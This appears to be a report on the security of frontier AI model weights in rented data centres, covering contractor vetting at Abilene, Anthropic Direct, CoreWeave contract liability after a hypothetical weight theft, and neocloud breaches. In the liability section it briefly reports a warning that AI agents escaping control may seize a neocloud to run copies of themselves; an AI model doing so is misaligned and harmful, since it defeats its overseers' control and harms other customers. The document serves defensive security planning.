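The two entries marked "presumably" matter most for the security of the weights. OpenAI might rent bare metal from Oracle and control the operating system, as it does at CoreWeave, or it might use more of Oracle's software. OpenAI has advertised jobs for Abilene that involve coordinating repairs with Oracle's teams, which suggests that Oracle's technicians do much of the hands-on work.

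More companies have a financial interest in the site. JPMorgan arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), and led a further $7.1 billion for the second, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Crusoe also has its own investors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) reports that the investment arm of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala was one of two lead investors in a $1.38 billion round. The round's investors together bought less than 14% of Crusoe.

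A minority shareholder normally has no right to enter a data hall, but owners and lenders commonly keep a right to inspect the property they have paid for. The lab does not choose any surveyors and engineers they send, so it should ask for its escort rules to cover these visitors as well.

### Size and status in late 2026

Construction began in June 2024, and the first two buildings had power within a year. The partners then expanded the venture to $15 billion and the plan to eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power, according to Crusoe (2025) and CommercialSearch. Sacra had expected the whole campus to be working by mid-2026, but by March the target was the end of the year, according to Converge Digest. In August, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* still ranked the campus first among Texas data centres under construction.

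OpenAI has therefore been running models on a site where builders were still working on other halls. Construction crews are large, change often and work for many small firms, so they are much harder to vet than a permanent repair team. A fence between the finished and unfinished buildings would probably improve security more than background checks on every builder.

OpenAI and Oracle planned to expand the campus onto neighbouring land, but OpenAI declined to go ahead, and Microsoft took over the project in March 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Crusoe (2026) describes the expansion as a separate 900-megawatt campus with two buildings and its own power plant, which would bring the whole site to about 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) gives September and November 2027 as the expected opening dates for the buildings and lists Microsoft as the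 owner of the chips.

Microsoft seems to deal with Crusoe directly, so its chain looks one company shorter than OpenAI's. If Microsoft wants Crusoe's electricians vetted, it can require that in its own contract. OpenAI might also benefit if Crusoe uses the same crew on both campuses and vets them all to Microsoft's standard.

But if OpenAI also wanted to bar contractors from working for two AI labs at once, Crusoe would need two crews when one might otherwise be enough.

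### One demand, passed down the chain

Suppose OpenAI decides that everyone who works inside the fence at Abilene must pass a check on their identity, criminal record and past jobs, and that OpenAI may reject anyone who fails. The companies don't appear to have published their contracts, so the table is based on how such contracts usually work.

| Step | How the other side can refuse | What can delay it | Who adds to the price |
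|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks Oracle | Oracle replies that its usual screening is enough | Oracle has to check what its lease lets it demand | Oracle, for its own technicians and for passing on Crusoe's bill |
| Oracle asks Crusoe | The lease gives Oracle a say only over people who enter its halls | Crusoe consults its co-owners and perhaps the lenders | Crusoe, for changing the lease or the way it runs the site |
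| Crusoe asks its subcontractors | A firm with plenty of other work turns the job down | Workers have to give permission, and the checks take weeks | The subcontractor, which agreed its fee before the rule existed |

Oracle can agree to the first part quickly, because it employs or hires the people who repair its servers. Guards, electricians and cooling engineers are harder for Oracle to cover. A tenant can usually decide who enters the rooms it rents, but the substation, the cooling plant and the gate may lie outside those rooms. Oracle has leased whole buildings, so it probably has broader rights than a tenant with one hall.

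Crusoe has less reason than Oracle to agree to OpenAI's security demands. If OpenAI left, Oracle would have to find another customer while still paying Crusoe rent on a lease that Sacra says runs for 15 years. OpenAI therefore has less influence over measures that need Crusoe's agreement, unless Oracle is willing to use its own bargaining power with Crusoe.

Oracle has some leverage over Crusoe, since it could lease more sites from Crusoe or stop leasing them. But the Abilene expansion shows how easily Crusoe can replace a customer. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia and Meta were both reportedly interested in the land before Microsoft took it.

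#### What the chain adds to cost and time

Suppose 1,000 people need checks at $500 each, and the subcontractors, Crusoe and Oracle each add a 15% margin:

- Cost of the checks: 1,000 × $500 = $500,000.
- Price to OpenAI: $500,000 × 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = about $760,000.

That is trivial for a campus of this size. The margins matter more for building work. The $120 million upgrade in the earlier example cost the lab $138 million with one host, but it would cost about $183 million if three companies each added a 15% margin in turn.

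Time is the bigger problem for vetting. If the three negotiations take six weeks each and must happen one after another, the talks take 18 weeks. With three more weeks for the checks, OpenAI waits about five months, at a site where Crusoe built the first two buildings in less than a year.

A request is also less likely to succeed if three companies must accept it instead of one. If each company independently has an 80% chance of accepting, the chance that all three accept is about 51%. In practice their answers affect each other, because Crusoe will take a request more seriously if Oracle has already agreed to pay for it.

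Even if everyone accepts the checks, proof that they took place has to pass back up the same chain. The subcontractor tells Crusoe that its workers have passed, Crusoe tells Oracle, and Oracle tells OpenAI. Privacy rules give each company a reason to pass on less detail than it received. OpenAI could end up with a certificate from Oracle about workers Oracle has never met.

An emergency will also call for the first exception to the rule within months. If a cooling pump fails at night and the only available engineer has not been vetted, Crusoe will want to let the engineer in, and OpenAI probably will too, because overheated servers have to shut down. The contracts should allow this with an escort and require Crusoe to tell OpenAI the next day.

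#### How a lab can get round the gap

The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to put the same term into its contracts with its own suppliers. It works best when agreed before those contracts are signed. Oracle had leased the first two buildings by October 2024, three months before OpenAI announced Stargate, so adding any missing term would have meant amending that lease.

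OpenAI could also ask Crusoe for a short direct agreement that covers only security. Lenders often sign similar agreements with a project's builders so they can deal with the builders directly if the borrower fails. Alternatively, the lease could name OpenAI as a beneficiary of particular clauses, since an outsider generally can't enforce a contract otherwise. Crusoe may dislike both options because they give it a second company to answer to, but neither requires it to spend much.

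If Crusoe refuses, OpenAI can narrow its demand to one that needs only Oracle's consent. It could require vetting only for people who enter a data hall. Locked doors between the halls and the cooling plant would then protect the weights from unvetted staff. Those staff could still shut the site down, so the narrower demand protects against theft better than against sabotage.

OpenAI already has employees at Abilene who could stand at the hall door and check names against a list. This option probably depends least on Crusoe.

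### Anthropic Direct

A lab can also remove companies from the chain. In October 2026 Anthropic described in its share prospectus an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It secures the building first and commits to most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. The first such site opened in 2026.

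Anthropic had begun doing this a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes Anthropic's plan to build custom sites with Fluidstack in Texas, New York and elsewhere. The prospectus names a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations. Fluidstack is itself a neocloud, so under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic still uses a neocloud but hires it to run a building instead of renting a cloud from it.

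Other deals have the same shape:

- In August 2026 Anthropic set up a platform called Theseus Infrastructure with the Australian investment firm Macquarie and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. The investors will own the platform, which will build and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic, according to Macquarie (2026).
- TeraWulf, which began in bitcoin mining, is to supply about 401 megawatts in Kentucky on a 20-year lease, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
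- In September Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to 1 gigawatt from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

OpenAI is moving the same way. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease for a campus more than eight times the size of the original one at Abilene.

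#### How much Anthropic has committed

Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This total includes ordinary cloud contracts, such as $121.3 billion with Google, so it is far more than the size of Anthropic Direct. The best source for the total is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November; the October version left it blank.

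Press reports give smaller totals because they count different things or use the October filing. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, for example, counts only leasing deals.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 2026 | Rijo |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Commitments in the October filing, plus an estimate for Google chips from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
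| $530 billion | Data centre leasing deals | The Information |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not yet started at the end of June 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |

Forlini also gives the five-year rent for Anthropic Direct as $125.2 billion. That figure comes from the October filing and may be out of date.

Some of the total depends on partners raising money or finding buildings. Cape Fear Advisors point out that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, almost the whole contract, ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility.

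This uncertainty gives Anthropic a good opportunity to ask for inspection rights and technician vetting in Lambda's lease, because Lambda still has to negotiate the lease and knows that Anthropic's money depends on it. Oracle signed its Abilene lease too early for OpenAI to do this easily.

#### Which layers Anthropic gains

| Layer | Who holds it under Anthropic Direct | What changes for Anthropic |
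|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Landlords, developers and power companies | Little, though it bears the fuel cost at some sites |
| Building | A partner owns and manages it | It can write security terms into its own lease and ask for changes to the design |
| Chips | A leasing company or other partner owns them | It chooses the type of chip and when to order |
| Management plane | Not public | It can ask to run this itself, because no cloud company needs it for other customers |
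| Operating system and software | Anthropic, presumably | About the same as renting bare metal |

Anthropic gains most from contracting directly with the company that runs the building. It can tell this operator to vet every technician, and the operator can pass the rule to its subcontractors. With two 15% margins instead of three, the $120 million upgrade would cost about $159 million rather than $183 million, and there would be one less round of negotiation. Anthropic has advertised for a security lead who can withhold approval before a site opens, which is much harder to arrange when another company is the tenant.

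But Anthropic still doesn't own much. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The leasing company carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that. Broadcom also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

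A company that owns chips wants them back in a condition it can sell, so the leases need to let Anthropic choose the firmware and destroy storage devices. Otherwise, the leasing company could restrict the lab just as a cloud company would. Global Data Center Hub notes that the Broadcom leases last five years, while some power and building contracts last 20. The same halls will therefore hold several generations of servers, and installers will enter each time the servers are replaced.

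Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" at Theseus's sites, which usually means the main tenant and doesn't rule out others. Each site will be built for Anthropic's needs, so Anthropic may well have the buildings to itself, but the lease should make that explicit. The lease should also apply the same entry rules to the owners' representatives as to any other visitor, particularly as one owner manages a foreign government's money.

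Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. A plant that serves one campus is a clear target for sabotage, and its operators will need the same vetting as the electricians. The lab will have a say in this only if the power contract provides for it.

### Whether a lab can threaten to build

Threatening to build its own site helps a lab in a negotiation only if the site would be ready in time.

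| Project | Start | Ready | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings at Abilene | June 2024 | Powered by mid-2025, in use by September | 12 to 15 months |
| All eight buildings | June 2024 | Target of end of 2026 | About 30 months |
| Microsoft's buildings next door | November 2025 | September and November 2027, as Epoch AI expects | 22 to 24 months |

These times don't include finding land and power. Texas has also introduced a moratorium on approving new data centres, which could delay a lab that hasn't started. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it is needed, but can place those orders during construction.

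A lab that started building its own site in December 2026 would open it in October 2028 at the speed of Microsoft's first building, or in December 2027 at the best speed seen at Abilene. So a host negotiating over a cluster for next spring can safely ignore a lab's threat to build its own.

Anthropic is in a stronger position because it started earlier. It can tell a host that it needs the cluster only until its own site opens. But Anthropic would probably like to have both. It told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, and The Information reports that it is pressing its partners to finish sites sooner because each extra server could be very profitable. That urgency will make it hard for Anthropic to turn down a working cluster over a dispute about escorts, and its own builders know this too.

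Many hosts are also vulnerable because they borrow against their customers' contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Musk, who competes with these hosts for customers, wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres. If he is even partly right, a neocloud without financing should worry about a tenant leaving to build its own data centres, but CoreWeave has little to fear because it has other buyers waiting.

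A lab can make the threat more credible by signing for less time. In the earlier example, it rents a cluster for five years at $200 million a month. Suppose it signs for two years instead, with an option to stay for three more if the host meets a list of security requirements:

- Money the host is sure of: 24 × $200 million = $4.8 billion.
- Money that depends on the option: 36 × $200 million = $7.2 billion.

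The host now has a strong reason to do the security work if it expects to have trouble finding another tenant in two years. But short contracts cost more. If the host charges 25% extra, the lab pays another $1.2 billion over the two years, almost nine times the cost of the $138 million upgrade. The lab should therefore pay the host directly for whatever it will sell at a reasonable price. A shorter contract makes sense only for terms the host won't sell that way, such as control of the management plane.

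Self-building could also help sooner, by setting a precedent. If Anthropic's own operators already vet their technicians and wait for its approval before opening a site, Anthropic can show a host that these terms are workable and what they cost. It would need to show hosts the relevant clauses, so it should avoid confidentiality terms that prevent this.

The threat to leave should carry more weight from about 2029. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave end between April 2029 and May 2031, and by then both labs should have large sites of their own. CoreWeave will be trying to renew contracts for ageing chips in buildings it still has to pay for. A lab that wants better access rights by then should write down now the terms on which it would stay.

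## When security terms are broken: notice, liability and exit

A lab's terms for staying with a host are of little use if the lab can do nothing when the host breaks them. A hypothetical theft from OpenAI's cluster shows how OpenAI's published agreement with CoreWeave would work after a security failure.

Suppose an intruder steals a CoreWeave administrator's password. The Security Standards require a second login check, but CoreWeave has switched it off on one management system. The intruder uses that system to copy some users' conversations and the weights of an unreleased OpenAI model. CoreWeave notices three weeks later.

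### Notice and investigation

Under clause 4(h) of the agreement that CoreWeave filed, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI of incidents in writing "without undue delay". CoreWeave redacted the next few words, which may set a firm deadline. OpenAI must report incidents to CoreWeave within 72 hours. CoreWeave's notice must summarise the incident, CoreWeave's response and the steps it recommends OpenAI take, but CoreWeave doesn't admit fault by sending it.

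CoreWeave leads the investigation inside its own systems, and OpenAI leads inside its environment. This thief crossed from one to the other, so each company has part of the evidence. CoreWeave must cooperate fully, preserve all related records and consult OpenAI on a plan to prevent a repeat. But if CoreWeave normally deletes login records after two weeks, the records from the first week of the theft are already gone. A lab should specify how long the host must keep its logs.

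The definition of a "Security Incident" also leaves a gap. It covers unauthorised access to OpenAI's confidential information, whatever the cause, and break-ins at subcontractors' facilities associated with that information. If CoreWeave had caught the intruder in its own management system before they reached anything of OpenAI's, the main text might not have required it to notify OpenAI. A lab would want to know about that near miss, because the next intruder could use the same route.

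### Claims by users and other outsiders

If users sue OpenAI over leaked conversations, clause 9(a) requires CoreWeave to defend OpenAI and pay the resulting costs to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of the Security Standards caused the incident. If OpenAI also neglected its own security duties, the two companies share the costs in proportion to their fault. CoreWeave controls the defence, but needs OpenAI's consent to any settlement that doesn't fully release OpenAI.

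OpenAI has to cover some claims against CoreWeave too. CoreWeave redacted the list, but the liability clause shows that it includes claims over unlawful use of the service, and that OpenAI's liability for these is unlimited. This could matter if a model attacks someone from a rented cluster. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the next AI agents to escape control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. If an OpenAI model did this at CoreWeave and harmed other customers, OpenAI could owe more than CoreWeave would for losing OpenAI's weights.

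### One theft, two readings of the liability clause

Clause 9(a) covers only claims by outsiders. OpenAI has to sue CoreWeave for breach of contract to recover its own losses, and the amount depends on which promise CoreWeave broke.

Clause 8 sets a general limit on what each company can owe the other. That limit does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breaches of confidentiality. A breach of the Security Standards has a separate limit. CoreWeave redacted both amounts.

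A second part of the clause may matter even more. It bars claims for lost revenue and other indirect losses, again with an exception for breaches of confidentiality. For breaches of the Security Standards, the exception covers only outsiders' claims. Suppose the theft costs OpenAI $10 billion in sales and $50 million in investigation and other direct costs:

| | Breach of confidentiality | Breach of the Security Standards only |
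|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total | None | Redacted |
| Lost revenue | OpenAI can claim it | Excluded |
| Most OpenAI could recover | $10.05 billion | $50 million, or less if the limit is lower |

OpenAI would argue that this breached confidentiality. Clause 6 requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's secrets from outsiders at least as carefully as it protects its own most important secrets, and CoreWeave had switched off a login check. Clause 8 also mentions damages from the disclosure of "Processed Customer Data" through a breach of clause 6, so its drafters evidently thought stored files could be confidential information.

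CoreWeave could reply that OpenAI never disclosed the weights to it, and only stored them on servers whose contents CoreWeave had promised not to look at. Elsewhere, the agreement lists processed data and confidential information separately. CoreWeave could add that the separate limit would have little purpose if every security failure were also a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI would answer that the limit still applies to failures that reveal no secrets, such as sabotage of a training run.

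OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, but not by enough to count on $10 billion. Both companies have given up the right to a jury, so a New York judge would decide. They would more likely settle, since a trial could expose details that neither wants made public.

The result would also change if the thief had bribed a technician. OpenAI would argue that this was wilful misconduct, for which liability is unlimited, and the clause expressly includes misconduct by subcontractors. CoreWeave would say that the technician had betrayed it too.

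The clause also lists costs that always count as direct damages, including notices to affected people, a year of credit monitoring, and fines owed to a "state or federal" agency. These costs fit a leak of names and addresses better than a theft of model weights. The wording on fines also doesn't obviously cover a fine from the European Commission.

### Meta gave up the better argument

Meta couldn't make OpenAI's argument. Under its agreement, which CoreWeave also filed, stored data is confidential information, but a breach of the clauses on security and customer data "shall not constitute a breach" of confidentiality. The same theft from Meta would fall under a redacted liability limit for security failures, and Meta couldn't claim for lost profits, lost goodwill or the cost of interrupted business. CoreWeave redacted a nearby sentence that might ease these restrictions.

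Meta also has less protection against third-party claims. The contract's main text requires CoreWeave to cover only claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property or contractual rights. Meta might therefore have to pay users whose data leaked, unless the data protection exhibits give it more protection.

Meta did get stronger rules on notice. CoreWeave must notify it "immediately", within a maximum time that is redacted, and may not discuss the incident with anyone else without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires it. The restriction on disclosure protects Meta's reputation, but it could stop CoreWeave from giving other customers a useful warning. If an intruder reached Meta's servers through a management system that OpenAI's cluster also used, CoreWeave could tell OpenAI about its own exposure but might not be able to explain how the attack on Meta worked.

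### What a host could pay

CoreWeave might not be able to pay $10 billion even if it clearly owed it. The company had almost $47 billion of debt when it reported its results in November 2026, and a quarterly net loss of $709 million, according to Wheatley. Its latest operating profit, before interest, was $207 million a quarter, and at that rate it would take about 12 years to earn $10 billion.

Gerut put CoreWeave's property and equipment, most of which is GPUs, at $46.7 billion in mid-2026, about as much as the company owed in November. Lenders whose loans are secured by the servers would normally be paid before OpenAI. CoreWeave would also find it difficult to borrow more to pay damages because, according to Dina, it has ruled out new unsecured debt for now.

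A judgment large enough to bankrupt CoreWeave would also hurt OpenAI, which could end the contract but might lose the cluster and any money it had prepaid. Neither main text requires CoreWeave to insure against a theft. A lab could ask for a policy that pays it directly, but an insurer is unlikely to cover anything close to $10 billion for one customer.

No payment would get stolen weights back. The thief could keep making copies, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore an order from a New York court. Much of the harm might fall on people outside the contract, such as victims of cyberattacks planned using the stolen model. The prospect of a large liability can still make a host more careful, so the limit on liability matters more for deterrence than for compensation.

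### Ending the contract

OpenAI can terminate for a "material breach" that CoreWeave doesn't cure within a redacted number of days after written notice. CoreWeave gets more time if it is making its best efforts to cure the breach and can finish by a second redacted deadline.

This procedure doesn't suit a theft of weights. CoreWeave would switch the login check back on and say it had cured the breach, while OpenAI would say a theft can't be cured because the thief would still have the weights. The agreement doesn't settle this dispute. It automatically treats a serious violation of the maintenance policy, and even a breach of the publicity clause, as a material breach, but the main text has no such rule for the Security Standards. A lab should add one, with a right to terminate after a serious theft whether or not the host fixes the cause.

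If OpenAI did terminate, CoreWeave would have to keep providing the service during a transition period. CoreWeave redacted the period's minimum and maximum lengths, but OpenAI can ask to shorten the minimum. OpenAI pays for the service it receives and can't refuse service merely to avoid the fees. The transition would give OpenAI time to move, but its remaining models would meanwhile stay with the host that lost the first one. Before giving notice, OpenAI should decide which weights to remove on the first day.

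The main text of Meta's contract with CoreWeave has no transition period. If Meta terminates because of CoreWeave's breach, it gets back any prepaid fees for the remaining term. The visible part of OpenAI's termination clause includes no such refund, and CoreWeave may use OpenAI's prepaid money to settle what OpenAI owes during the transition.

The threat to leave is weak mainly because of the market. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that "GPU supply has gone to zero". In the earlier example, a lab pays $200 million a month for a cluster that brings in about $400 million. If it leaves and needs six months to find a replacement:

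- The lab loses $2.4 billion of revenue and saves $1.2 billion of rent, so it is $1.2 billion worse off.
- If the host relets the cluster at once for 25% more, it gains $50 million a month.

The host may fear bad publicity more than having its servers sit empty after a lab leaves. If a theft became public, the host would find it harder to win other labs as customers, and lenders might charge it more.

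### Incidents at hosts so far

No neocloud appears to have publicly disclosed a theft of a frontier lab's weights. The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks doesn't rent out training clusters, but its customers also trusted it with valuable data.

Fireworks discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. A second began later that month at a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The intruder used the provider to reach those machines and more customer data. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that model weights were affected, though it isn't clear whose.

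Fireworks AI told customers about its second breach on 9 November, 16 days after the intruder had reached the machines, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A lab that took 16 days to report a theft after its host discovered it would miss the five-day deadline in the EU Code of Practice.

The damage spread beyond Fireworks:

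- Uber had given Fireworks access to a cloud environment. An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts never went off, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*.
- Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. David reports that passwords in those records led to a tampered software extension.
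- Notion, a workspace app, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks and offered the affected drivers credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly 7,900 people were affected, based on state filings. Even at $100 a person, notices and monitoring would cost Uber about $790,000. Uber could react quickly because Fireworks was one of many suppliers, whereas a lab that disconnected a main cluster would stop its own service.

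The lack of a known theft at a neocloud is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice. If it does notice, both CoreWeave agreements restrict what the companies may reveal. Stock market rules help a little, because Anthropic, as a public company, must now promptly disclose material information to investors, according to *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026). But a company can decide that an incident isn't material. *Cybersecurity Monday* also describes neoclouds and inference providers as growing targets.

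Tests by outsiders also give reason to doubt that silence about breaches means customers are secure. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At some of them, the researchers could see information about other customers, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run code on another's system. Most of the flaws were simple, such as old software and wrong settings.

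Frontier labs are probably less exposed than these results suggest. Nanos and colleagues say that these labs rent bare-metal servers and generally limit the host to read-only access to its own systems. If that is right, labs have more control in practice than the main text of OpenAI's agreement shows.

The providers' reactions are just as useful to a lab. One provider's marketing team twice asked the testers to remove or reword a finding because it could damage the brand. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers told the providers' customers and investors, and every provider eventually fixed the problems. OpenAI could not easily do the same, because its agreement with CoreWeave makes most of its test results CoreWeave's confidential information. A lab should ask for the right to tell the host's other affected customers about any flaw still unfixed after, say, 90 days.

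### Better ways to enforce

A lab needs penalties that it can afford to use while it stays in the cluster. The two published agreements contain few of them.

| Tool | How it works | In the published main texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | An outside firm inspects the host and reports to the lab | No; both customers can ask for information, and OpenAI can run its own tests |
| Service credits | The host loses part of its rent while a weakness stays open | None for security; the exhibits on service levels aren't public |
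| Staged orders | The lab orders more only if the host has met its security terms | Each purchase needs an order form, but nothing ties it to security |
| Step-in rights | The lab temporarily takes over a job that the host does badly | No |
| Withheld renewal | The lab declines to extend the contract | Neither text has renewal terms |
| Withheld rent | The lab stops paying until the host fixes the problem | Both forbid it |

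Audits should come first because the other tools depend on them. Without an agreed auditor, the host can deny that a weakness exists, and the lab then has to go to court to claim even a small credit.

Microsoft's contract with Nebius already provides service credits for late delivery and poor uptime, so a host might accept them for security too. The credits have to be large enough to make delay more expensive than the repair. On rent of $200 million a month, a 5% credit costs the host $10 million a month, so it could put off a $120 million fix for a year before the credits exceeded the cost of the fix. A 10% credit shortens that to six months. Much larger credits could push CoreWeave's income from the contract below the minimum that its lenders require.

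Staged orders put more money at risk without taking any away from the host. They suit a contract with CoreWeave, whose customers advanced it $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub. A lab that makes its next advance conditional on a clean audit can apply pressure within months, while a threat not to renew may have little effect until 2029. But another customer may take the capacity during the audit. The lab should reserve the capacity with a fixed-price option and keep the right to a refund if the host fails the audit after the lab has paid.

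Step-in rights are the most useful remedy in an emergency. If the host left a management system open to intruders, the lab could take over the system's administrator accounts until the host repaired it. Lenders might accept this more readily than termination because the rent would continue. The host would worry about who pays if the lab's staff break something, and it could reasonably refuse if the management plane serves several customers. The right works best on a separate plane, at a site where the lab already has people who know the equipment.
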